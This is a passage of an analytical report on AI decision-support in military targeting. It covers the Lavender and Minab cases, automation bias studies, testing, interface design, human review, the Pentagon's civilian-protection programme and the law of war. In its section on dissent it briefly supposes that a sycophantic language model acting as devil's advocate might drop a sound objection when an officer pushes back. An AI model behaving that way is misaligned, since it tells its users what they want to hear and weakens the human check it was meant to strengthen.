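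The most disputed claim concerns the human check. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. According to the sources, staff mainly confirmed that the person was male, since the armed groups had no women. Such a check can catch few errors. If 10 of every 100 identifications are wrong and two of those ten people are women, the check removes the two women and leaves eight wrong names among 98, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to just over 8.

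Israel's military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides could partly be describing the same software in different words, because one person might call a program that cross-references sources and returns a score a database, while another might call it a prediction system. But they also disagree on facts, especially whether staff examined the evidence behind each name.

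The Washington Post published a longer account of Israel's use of AI in December 2024. It too described Lavender as a tool that predicts how likely a Palestinian is to be a militant, which is hard to reconcile with the military's denial. But an Israeli intelligence official told the Post that an officer had to approve any recommendation, and the military claimed that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The Post also found that senior officers had argued over whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny. Kahn and co-authors have since cited the Post's account as a reason to doubt that officers approved targets in seconds.

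Their doubt is reasonable if the claim is that the whole process took seconds. Abraham's officer described only the confirmation of Lavender's identification, and other people still had to locate the target and choose a weapon. His account is also consistent with a rule that an officer must sign off, since an officer can sign in 20 seconds. Practice may have differed between units and between the first weeks of the war and later months. Logs showing when staff opened and approved each file would help settle the matter, but Israel has not published any. The evidence that a scoring tool exists is fairly strong, but the claims about the error rate and the typical length of a review come from a small number of anonymous people.

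### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on anonymous officials, including some who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Livingstone (2026) reports a higher toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

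The error came from a record that was correct when people entered it. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful part of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall appeared between the school and the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg dates the completed separation to 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The American record still classified the site as a Guard facility in 2026.

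At least one intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database used in targeting. The people who prepared the target apparently never saw this newer evidence, which could have shown that the old entry was out of date.

Staff entered the site in Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials did not explain how much of that recommendation came from software rather than people. It is also not publicly known what Maven displayed about the site, such as the age of the classification or of the latest image. The error would suggest careless users if the screen showed "last reviewed 2012", and poor design as well if it showed no date.

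The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The officials said this had left less time to finalise targets. With Maven, work on target lists took staff several minutes, compared with hours in past conflicts. Some personnel at Central Command, which carried out the attack, also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why they expected this.

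If that account is right, the error was one of omission. To use invented numbers, suppose that 2 percent of the records for 1,000 targets are out of date. A system that catches 90 percent of those records misses two, while a system that does not check for them misses all 20. Staff who believe they have the first system but have the second underestimate the danger tenfold, even though the software works as its makers intended.

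A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Nobody has published evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users often understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. Palantir's denial and the finding of over-reliance can therefore both be true. Palantir has since added a check of the underlying intelligence, which makes it easier to see why users had expected one, but doesn't justify that expectation.

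People trained to look for civilians did not review the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. The officials blamed both those cuts and a decision not to involve the group in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. If each target took an hour, reviewing 1,000 targets would have taken ten people 100 hours each, and one person 1,000 hours. A review might not have caught the mistake, especially if the reviewers had started from the same record.

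CNN's reporting puts more of the blame on commanders. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, officials told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If commanders already knew that the intelligence was old, faith in the software explains less of what happened. The warnings also concerned potential targets in general, which suggests that the database had many out-of-date entries, and so a systematic skew rather than a single mistake in the school's record. Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts are compatible, because staff could have trusted Maven while their superiors ignored the warnings, but neither outlet has published the documents that would show which mattered more.

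A UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed in its legal duty to take every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target. The mission said this failure "went beyond negligence". Its legal judgement does not depend on who trusted the software. According to the Hindustan Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the school strike and another strike that day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, amounted to the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report is not binding. The Pentagon declined to comment on it, and a senior administration official said that the United States does not target civilians.

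The Pentagon's findings remain secret. An official told CNN that an officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry, which began in March. The officer submitted findings in April, the official said, but the work continued because the mistakes went back years. The Jerusalem Post reported that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One source said this was because the review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Others said Central Command had blocked access to the inquiry's interviews, even for commanders who were still launching strikes against Iran and could have learned from them.

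Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources who said senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. There was no known release in the days after the vote. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of its completion, but the Pentagon says the inquiry is still under way, so the 30 days might not start for some time.

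### Different mixtures of error

The four cases combine false or outdated human input, misplaced trust in a system, and correct information that people disregarded.

| Case | What people had put in | Misplaced trust in the system | Correct information disregarded | Evidence of social bias in a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A rule that made Iranian tracks enemies by default, and an "F-14" tag | One stray transponder reading | A steady climb on the consoles | No trained model |
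| Patriot | Very broad rules for recognising missiles | False missile tracks and classifications | None known | No trained model |
| Lavender | A loose definition of "Hamas operative", according to one source | Approvals in seconds, according to officers whose account Israel disputes | Unknown | Suggestive, but no published test |
| Minab | An outdated site record | Reliance on warnings that Maven did not give | An analyst's note, and warnings to commanders, according to officials | None published |

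A remedy for one of these cases could have made another worse. Greater trust in the automated data would have helped the crew of the Vincennes, whose consoles showed the correct altitude, but not the crew that shot down the Tornado. More human judgement might have saved the Tornado if the crew that fired on it had also had better information, but the Vincennes crew was already relying heavily on human judgement. Neither more trust in Maven's software nor more scepticism about it would have corrected the record for Minab, unless someone sceptical had also checked a recent satellite image.

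None of the four cases shows that social bias in a trained model, by itself, caused a death. Lavender comes closest, because the people labelled as militants in its training data reportedly included civilians, and its users reportedly took being male as confirmation that a person was a target. To show that the model itself was biased, an investigator would need to check its scores for militants and civilians against reliable evidence of who they were, then compare its errors across occupations, neighbourhoods, ages and sexes. The investigator would also have to separate the model's part in each death from the effects of the chosen threshold, the brief review and the commanders' rules on how many bystander deaths they would accept.

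The older cases are also much better documented than the recent ones. Fogarty's team could compare a sailor's memory of 7,800 feet with a recorded altitude of 12,950 feet. No comparable record is public for Lavender or for Maven's display of the school. Public inquiries tend to follow disasters, so we cannot tell from these four cases how often such systems mislead their users or how often a crew or staff notices a mistake in time.

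## Checks on the system and on the people who use it

The usual remedy for such failures is to require a person to approve every target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Civilian experiments support them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task.

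An approver prevents a strike on a mistaken target only if several things go right. In an invented example, an officer has time to review half of the mistaken targets and has outside evidence on 40 percent of those. The officer notices that the evidence conflicts with the target 80 percent of the time, and persuades the commander to stop the strike in 90 percent of those cases. The approval step then stops about 14 percent of the mistakes (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9). Giving the officer time to review every target would raise that only to about 29 percent, because outside evidence would still be missing in most cases. The analyst who telephoned NATO headquarters about the target in Belgrade had time to raise a doubt but no specific evidence to support it.

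### Before use: data, tests and contracts

Armies can look for outdated and doubtful records before any software uses them. Each database entry would include the date the site was last examined and the source used. Each training example would include who chose the label and what that person could see. If 2 percent of sites changed use every year, a record would have a 2 percent chance of being wrong one year after the last check and an 18 percent chance after ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Staff who can sort targets by the date of their last check would therefore know which to re-examine first.

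The case for such dates rests on disasters like the one at Minab rather than on trials. Dates can also mislead. An analyst who copies a 2012 assessment into a 2026 target file creates a document dated 2026, and a clerk who clears a backlog by clicking "reviewed" makes hundreds of old entries look new.

The experts SIPRI consulted wanted operators to know what the training data contained, how people had labelled it and how the system performed in tests. Companies often treat this information as a trade secret. Some government representatives said they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many states would insist on that. Private firms also build general-purpose models without knowing where an army will use them. An army can realistically demand a full history for its own target database, but probably not for the text used to train a commercial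 language model.

Testing a system separately on each group and setting can reveal skews that an overall accuracy figure hides. Such tests are expensive for small groups because a reliable result takes many images. If a system detects the person in all 30 test images of wheelchair users, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. With no errors in *n* cases, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so lowering it to 1 percent takes 300 images with no misses. Five groups, four kinds of terrain and three seasons make 60 combinations, so a full test would require 18,000 images. Testers will have to choose the combinations that matter most for the planned operation, and an army that moves to a new region will need new tests. Even a large test won't reveal a mistake that its answer key shares with the training data.

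Contracts determine whether anyone can demand such tests. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, urge states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test methods. They want states to set these requirements before inviting bids, since adding safeguards to a finished product is harder. They also want buyers to ask whether the task requires AI at all.

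A promise that a system will be "reliable" gives an army little to enforce. A more useful contract might require that at least 95 percent of the vehicles the system marks as launchers be launchers, in a test the army runs in the region where it intends to use the system, with images the supplier has never seen. It could also require the supplier to announce every change to the model and let the army repeat the test. Given the confusion over what Maven checked, the contract might also require the screen to list the checks the software does not perform.

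Goussac and Boulanin stress that a supplier's assurance cannot replace independent testing, for which an army must employ its own experts or hire outside ones. A Pentagon plan calls for standard contract language on independent tests and performance monitoring, and Britain has a platform, the AI Model Arena, that compares models on defence tasks. However, Goussac and Boulanin had difficulty establishing how states carry out their commitments when they buy AI, so there is little evidence that better contracts have reduced errors.

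Speed can weaken this check too. Armies increasingly buy an early version of a system and improve it in use, so a test of the first version may be a poor guide to the fifth. They also work more closely with suppliers to find out what the technology can do. This gives armies a chance to ask hard questions, but it also gives companies a chance to persuade them that they need whatever the companies sell.

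An army can also limit what a system is used for. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would let autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as weapons stores, and would keep the weapons out of populated areas. They proposed these limits for weapons, not advice, but a similar rule could let a decision-support system rank vehicles and depots while barring it from scoring people. The system would then depend less on guesses about behaviour, but the army might miss real fighters whom such scores would have found. The rule would also need technical enforcement, because a language model approved for drafting flying orders will also answer a question about an enemy's intentions unless engineers block it.

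### What the screen shows

Once a system is in use, its display can retain the uncertainty about a detection that is usually lost before the briefing. The commander's brief would include the score, the error rate in similar conditions, and the origin and date of each source. "Of 100 vehicles with this score in our tests, 13 were not launchers" is harder to mistake for certainty than "0.87".

The way an AI system expresses uncertainty affects how people respond to its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

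Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing a model's confidence helped people decide when to trust it, but did not by itself improve their decisions. An officer who learns that a risk score is doubtful may have no better evidence to use instead. The system may also be overconfident in a city where nobody has tested it.

Commands also need to agree on what their words for certainty mean. The Pentagon's watchdog, the Department of Defense OIG (2026), examined an instruction to the Joint Staff, the senior military planning staff, to standardise these terms. The Joint Staff issued a common vocabulary through its manuals. The watchdog objected that manuals are only advisory, and that the Joint Staff had not standardised how confident the officer authorising a strike must be before treating a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that it had been told to standardise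 only the vocabulary. Even if that is correct, two commands could read the same "high confidence" and reach different decisions. Department of Defense OIG's *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, an advisory that remains classified, makes two recommendations on targeting terms and practices.

Designers often suggest that a system explain its recommendations. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to make their decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. For example, a system that marks a vehicle as a launcher could highlight the long tube on its back, and an officer might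 find that convincing even though a drilling rig also has a long tube.

Explanations help more when they make a mistake easy to see. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. For a suspected launcher, a dated close-up beside pictures of a launcher and a rig would probably be more useful than a paragraph of reasons. Analysts have no similarly quick way to check a risk score that combines thousands of phone records.

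### Judging before the advice appears

Another remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to do this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. In one design, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's and could then change it. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

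Together, these designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation alone did, but did not eliminate it. They helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an army that chooses software by asking users what they like could reject the safer version.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They seem to have been defending their first answers.

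Recording a judgment first also lets investigators see what the officer thought before seeing the software's output, and it can catch omissions. An analyst who searches an image for civilians before seeing the system's boxes and labels may find people the system missed. Designers would have to hide the boxes and labels at first, whereas Maven's process usually starts with them. An analyst cannot search every image from scratch without losing most of the software's benefit, but a staff could reserve this kind of search for images of places it is about to strike.

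### Second opinions, dissent and caseload

Independent verification guards against false corroboration. Staff look for evidence that the system did not supply, such as a new image of the site, a source on the ground or a list of hospitals from an aid organisation. Software can help by tracing each report to its origin, so that five documents that repeat one drone video count as a single source. SIPRI recommends several layers of checking against other sources, partly because this counters the reviewer's own prejudices.

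Requiring independent confirmation is a weak check if staff accept sources that are not independent. A reviewer may open a different program and see the same entry under another heading. Adversaries can also plant matching stories in several places. Collecting new evidence takes drones, satellites and translators away from other work, so staff will be tempted to settle for confirmation from existing files.

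Appointing a formal dissenter addresses the reluctance to challenge a plan that everyone else supports. This officer must argue, for example, that the target is a school or that the enemy brigade is only exercising, and needs access to evidence outside the target file. However, in experiments, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking in groups than someone playing devil's advocate. People may discount objections when they know that somebody was told to make them.

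Software could also play devil's advocate. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave groups an AI's recommendation and used a language model to argue against either that recommendation or the majority view. They found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately, usually without a large increase in perceived workload. The more ambitious proposal in War on the Rocks is an AI "red team" that would continuously test targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. However, officers would soon stop paying attention to a tool that objects to every target, and a sycophantic model might withdraw a sound objection when an officer pushes back.

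Limiting the number of cases per reviewer protects the time these checks need. A lighter load may not be enough, however, since harder tasks and interruptions made no difference to errors in the earlier prescribing experiment. Rare mistakes are also hard to spot at any pace. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search pictures of cluttered objects for tools. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

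An army could plant known mistakes among the real target nominations to keep reviewers alert and to measure how well the review works. Suppose a staff plants 20 mistakes and its reviewers catch 12, or 60 percent. If they also find 15 real mistakes, there were probably about 25 real mistakes (15 divided by 0.6), and about ten got through. The estimate holds only if the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones. The staff would also need a foolproof way to withdraw every planted target before anyone could strike it.

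### Training

Some forms of training reduce biased judgment. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave people a single training session on errors that matter in intelligence analysis, such as looking only for evidence that confirms a belief. A computer game with practice and personal feedback reduced these biases by at least 32 percent immediately and by at least 24 percent two months later. Instructional videos had smaller immediate effects. The researchers did not test automation bias. After Skitka's students learned about that bias, they followed fewer wrong instructions from the automated aid but missed just as many events that it failed to announce. The West Point cadets did better than civilians, but training may not have been the reason.

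The Joint Special Operations Command has its own training in cognitive bias and requires it in mission rehearsals and before deployment. The Department of Defense OIG found that the regional and specialist commands needed clear, standard training of this kind, especially because most of them had not recently carried out strikes and had less experienced staff. SIPRI recommends that commanders, operators, and the people who review new weapons learn to recognise bias in AI, but leaves open whether that would overburden users in fast operations. Training can teach officers that a model may be biased against a community and what to ask about it, but they cannot tell from one nomination whether the bias affected it, so they need that information from the system and the staff.

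### After use: logs, investigations and corrections

A useful log would save the version of the model, the score and threshold, the age of the database entry, the officer's first judgment, the advice and the final decision, so that an investigator could reconstruct what each person saw. With this record and reliable evidence of what was at the site, an army could calculate how often its officers accept wrong advice and reject good advice. Without such a log, it may remain unknown whether AI was used in a strike, as happened after the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

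War on the Rocks points to the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators can question an analyst, but they may be unable to follow how a model reached its score. They can still rerun the saved version of the model with one input changed, such as the date of an image, and see whether the score changes. Such tests would show which inputs affect the score, but not why an officer agreed with the model.

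Investigations of harm can show what was really there. The farmers in the earlier example were recorded as combatants because nobody looked, and an investigation would have revealed the error. But forces tend to learn about harm where journalists, relatives or aid workers can report it. If a military investigates only those cases, its records will improve for well-connected towns but remain wrong for remote villages. Random checks of strikes that drew no complaint would reduce this gap, though investigators may be unable to reach some sites safely.

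Corrections then have to reach every copy of the mistake. Suppose a database wrongly lists a clinic as a barracks, and staff have used the entry in four target files, a map and a set of training images. Correcting the database leaves those six products unchanged. If each product were linked to the original entry, software could flag them all. The analyst who noticed changes at the school in Minab logged them in a system that had no such link to the targeting database.

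### The civilian-protection programme

In 2022 the Pentagon began building an organisation to do much of this work. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline of September 2025. One objective was to reduce mistaken identification of targets and the cognitive biases that contribute to it. Another was to create a shared database of civilian harm. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to advise commands and spread lessons from past mistakes.

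The Department of Defense OIG's review, dated 13 May 2026, found real progress up to February 2025. By then, seven objectives were mostly complete and four partly complete according to its summary, but the appendix puts the numbers at six and five. The review found that the Pentagon had fully met none of them by the deadline, although the Joint Staff maintains that one was complete. Slow hiring, late guidance and weak oversight had caused delays before the policy change. Only three of ten commands could show that they had at least partly included the civilian environment in their operational or contingency plans.

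In February 2025 the Army secretary and the acting policy chief proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped work. The Army ended funding for the database and for the instructors of its red-team course. It had revived the course in 2023 to teach officers to challenge plans and avoid mistaken identifications. The Joint Staff says it has begun exploring replacement training with the University at Albany.

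The centre employed about 40 people in January 2025 and then lost about two thirds of them, which would leave about 13 (Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, 2026). Before the cuts, it had given basic training to 212 people from military commands, intelligence agencies and other departments. Wes Bryant, its former chief of harm assessments, told The Intercept (2026) that most of the remaining staff's work is "being thrown into the wind". In July, ten Democratic lawmakers complained to Hegseth about the cuts (The Intercept, 2026). The Intercept has also reported that the department brought in AI assessments as it cut these staff.

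The loss of the database limits what commanders can learn. On the day the review came out, the commander overseeing the war in Iran said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). A working database could have helped, but this one was not ready. Although the review's main text describes it as on track for October 2025, the appendix says test users had found it unusable.

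Officials and critics dispute the review for opposite reasons. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, rejected its call for a plan to ensure the department complies with the law on civilian harm, and said the centre still had full-time staff. According to the inspector general, the Joint Staff wanted several criticisms deleted but offered no further evidence. The centre's former assessments chief called the review a "whitewash". Just Security raised doubts about the inspector general's political independence, but found that many of the review's conclusions matched earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group.

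The watchdog gathered its evidence between October 2024 and September 2025, before the war with Iran, and assessed a programme rather than any AI system. Its review shows that a check can disappear without a formal decision to abolish it, but cannot show how many mistaken strikes the full programme would have prevented.

### AI as a check on people

Software might do some of the missing checks. A program can compare each target's classification with the latest image, search other databases for the same coordinates, and flag an entry that nobody has reviewed for ten years. Unlike a human reviewer, it does not become less careful after hundreds of files. Palantir reportedly added a check of the underlying intelligence after the strike on the school in Minab, but there is no public test of how many outdated records it finds.

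Some evidence supports the broader claim that algorithms can reduce human bias. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used records of American bail decisions to simulate an algorithm deciding whom to jail before trial. They estimated that it could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 percent without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. But courts record whether a released defendant fails to appear or is arrested again, whereas armies often lack a comparable record of who was really a fighter.

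How much a checking tool adds depends on which data it can search. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are outdated. For 12 of them, a newer image or report exists in a system the tool can search, and it flags 90 percent of those, or about 11. For the other eight, the newer evidence is in an unconnected system or does not exist, so the tool misses them. It also flags 5 percent of the 980 current records, or 49. Staff spend half an hour on each flag and resolve it correctly. The table compares this with a full review by people who obtain new images and catch 80 percent of the outdated records.

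| Check (invented figures) | Stale records found | Stale records missed | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Tool, with people reviewing its 60 flags | 11 | 9 | 30 |
| People review all 1,000 records | 16 | 4 | 500 |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 18 | 2 | 500 |

The tool is much better than no check and costs little. But if an army uses it to justify ending the full review, nine stale records get through instead of four. Staff may also take the lack of a flag as proof that a record is sound, which would repeat the mistake reported at Minab.

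The main objection to using a second system is that it may share the first one's data and so repeat its mistakes. Buying the second model from another company may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

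Automated checks can still be useful despite this objection, because a tool can find a conflict between two sources without establishing which is right. But the objection does mean an army should judge a checking tool by the separate evidence it adds. A simple program that compares target coordinates with an aid agency's current list of schools might catch an error that two advanced language models miss. The list could be incomplete too, so a site missing from it could still be a school.

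An AI that selects which concerns reach the commander can hide some of them, a danger War on the Rocks calls the "triage trap". If a checking tool sends only its ten most serious warnings, an eleventh about a school may go unread. Reviewers therefore need to be able to see the warnings the tool suppressed and inspect a random sample of the targets it passed.

### What the checks cost in time

How much a check delays a strike depends heavily on the target. Many opening strikes of a war hit fixed sites that planners have listed for years. If each site took one person half an hour, ten people could review 1,000 of them in just over six working days. Doing this before the war need not delay the attack, although the reviewers would have to recheck sites whose use might have changed since.

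The choice is harder when the target appears to be a mobile launcher. Suppose there is a 13 percent chance that it is something else, in which case a strike would kill six civilians. An immediate strike would cause 0.78 civilian deaths on average (0.13 × 6). A quick check that catches 80 percent of mistakes would reduce this to about 0.16. But if the delay gives a real launcher a 20 percent chance to escape and kill ten people, the check also adds 1.74 deaths on average (0.87 × 0.20 × 10). With the other figures unchanged, the check saves lives overall only if the chance of escape is below about 7 percent. The calculation treats all deaths alike, which is a moral choice, and it does not replace the attacker's legal duty to verify the target.

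Some checks take less time than they appear to. Fogliato and colleagues found that recording a provisional answer first did not make radiologists take longer on the task. Mistakes also take up time. Military officials told the Department of Defense OIG that misidentified targets waste munitions and pull staff away from their normal duties to deal with the harm. But War on the Rocks warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

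The staff can also use some of the time saved for checks. If preparing a target once took three hours and now takes ten minutes, a half-hour review still leaves the staff more than four times as fast as before. They will have time for that review only if the commander does not use all the saved hours to ask for more targets.

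## Legal duties and official rules

A commander who uses all the time AI saves to attack more targets may also be breaking the law. International humanitarian law requires attackers to check each target, whether a person or a machine proposed it. SIPRI notes that none of this law's treaties or customary rules mention bias, so lawyers have to work out what its general duties require of someone who receives a biased recommendation. Three of those duties matter most.

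| Duty | What it requires | How a skewed recommendation can lead to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objectives | The software presents a civilian or a civilian building as a target |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | The software undercounts civilians or overstates the target's value |
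| Precautions in attack | Do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm | The staff approve the target without checking it, or the military chose its data carelessly |

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties in writing. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the same duties exist in customary law, which binds every party to an armed conflict.

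### Distinction

The rule of distinction protects civilians, as well as fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. In a war between states, a soldier's status usually makes him a lawful target, but in a war against an armed group, whether someone is a lawful target depends mainly on what they do. Software that looks for the group's fighters therefore has to interpret behaviour, and bias enters most easily at that step.

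A commander has to decide about a particular person, whatever the score. Lawyers disagree about how specific a target profile must be. Some of the experts SIPRI cites think general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person in context, while others think the law gives armies broad discretion. SIPRI itself thinks a criterion falls outside that discretion if it is unreasonable and leads to foreseeable, systematic errors. In the hypothetical village with 500 young men and 10 fighters, a commander who knew those numbers could foresee that the other 490 identifications would be wrong.

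Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian and, when unsure, to presume that a school is in civilian use. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to require a similar presumption unless the available information indicates a military target. The reported rule for counting dead men of military age started from the opposite assumption. Neither the Protocol nor the manual sets a percentage at which doubt ends, so a score of 0.87 cannot by itself settle whether a target is military.

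### Proportionality

Participants in SIPRI's workshop discussed a system that estimated how many civilians were near a target and recommended a weapon based on its blast radius, angle and payload. If such a system undercounted civilians, the error could affect both the decision to attack and the choice of weapon.

In a hypothetical case, software detects 12 phones near an ammunition depot and reports 12 civilians. The staff know that only 40 percent of residents carry phones, so a better estimate is 30 (12 divided by 0.4). A commander who accepts the risk to 12 people has relied on a figure the staff could have corrected. If nobody could reasonably have known that so few residents carried phones, the attack might still be lawful, because its legality depends on the harm a commander could have expected, not the harm that followed.

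The law does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. A precise estimate of civilian deaths can therefore make the final judgement look more exact than it is, even when the estimate is correct.

Unequal undercounting can also lead a commander to accept more risk to civilians in one community than in another. Suppose a system detects 95 percent of civilians in one community and 70 percent in another, and a commander refuses any strike that would endanger more than 19 detected civilians. At that limit, the commander would accept a risk to 20 actual civilians in the first community and 27 in the second. Each strike might still pass the proportionality test, because the expected advantage might outweigh harm to 27 people.

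A ban on "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex, might cover this difference. The ban clearly protects prisoners and others in a party's power, but states and lawyers have not settled whether it also applies to targeting. According to SIPRI, attackers arguably have to prevent discriminatory effects anyway, because they must take constant care to spare all civilians.

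### Precautions

The duty to take precautions is probably the most useful of the three for judging a staff that relies on software, because it concerns what people did before the attack. According to SIPRI, users who act on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or verifying the target breach this duty rather than the duty of distinction. A negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough, without proof that they intended harm.

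Attackers must do what is feasible, which another weapons treaty defines as what is practicable given all the humanitarian and military circumstances. A staff with an hour and a drone overhead can look at a building again, but a crew with one minute may be unable to.

Whether a lack of time excuses missing checks depends partly on who created the time pressure. Britain tested a digital targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025 and presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that chooses to work at such speed cannot use the shortage of time to excuse missing checks. This argument is persuasive for fixed sites that planners listed months earlier. It is weaker for a launcher about to fire, because the enemy has set the deadline and a delay could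 also kill civilians.

SIPRI says the duty to take proper care arguably covers the design of a system, so a military that trained one only on data from Western media outlets might have failed in that duty long before a commander saw a target. Bruun and Bo conclude that measures against bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice. States have not said which measures the law requires, and SIPRI wants them to clarify whether verification must include several rounds of review and deliberate checks for bias.

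### When an officer may rely on a system

The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg took a similar approach when it tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. It acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary, given the situation as he saw it. Today an honest belief is not enough if the commander skipped a feasible check.

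An officer has good grounds to rely on a vehicle detector if testers have tried it on similar terrain, the staff know how often it errs, and an analyst has examined a recent image. The officer no longer has good grounds if he or she has heard that the detector confuses launchers with drilling rigs and still does not ask for another image. A good overall test result would not justify relying on the detector then, because the officer knew about that weakness.

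Commanders cannot catch some errors. The hypothetical model trained on strike records passed its test even though it mistook farmers for fighters, so a commander who relied on it might have done everything feasible, while the people who chose the records might not have. The state is responsible for the conduct of both because they acted as part of its armed forces.

Criminal guilt is harder to establish. The main war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an attacker who mistakenly believed the target was military usually lacks it. Commanders can also be guilty if they should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent them, but this rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which software cannot do. A skewed recommendation can therefore lead to an unlawful attack for which no court would convict anyone.

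Human Rights Watch says military AI creates an accountability gap, partly because secrecy and opaque design make it hard for victims to seek redress. Missing logs can widen this gap, but it existed before these systems. After the 2015 American strike on the hospital in Kunduz, the military disciplined 16 people but did not treat the strike as a war crime, because investigators found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

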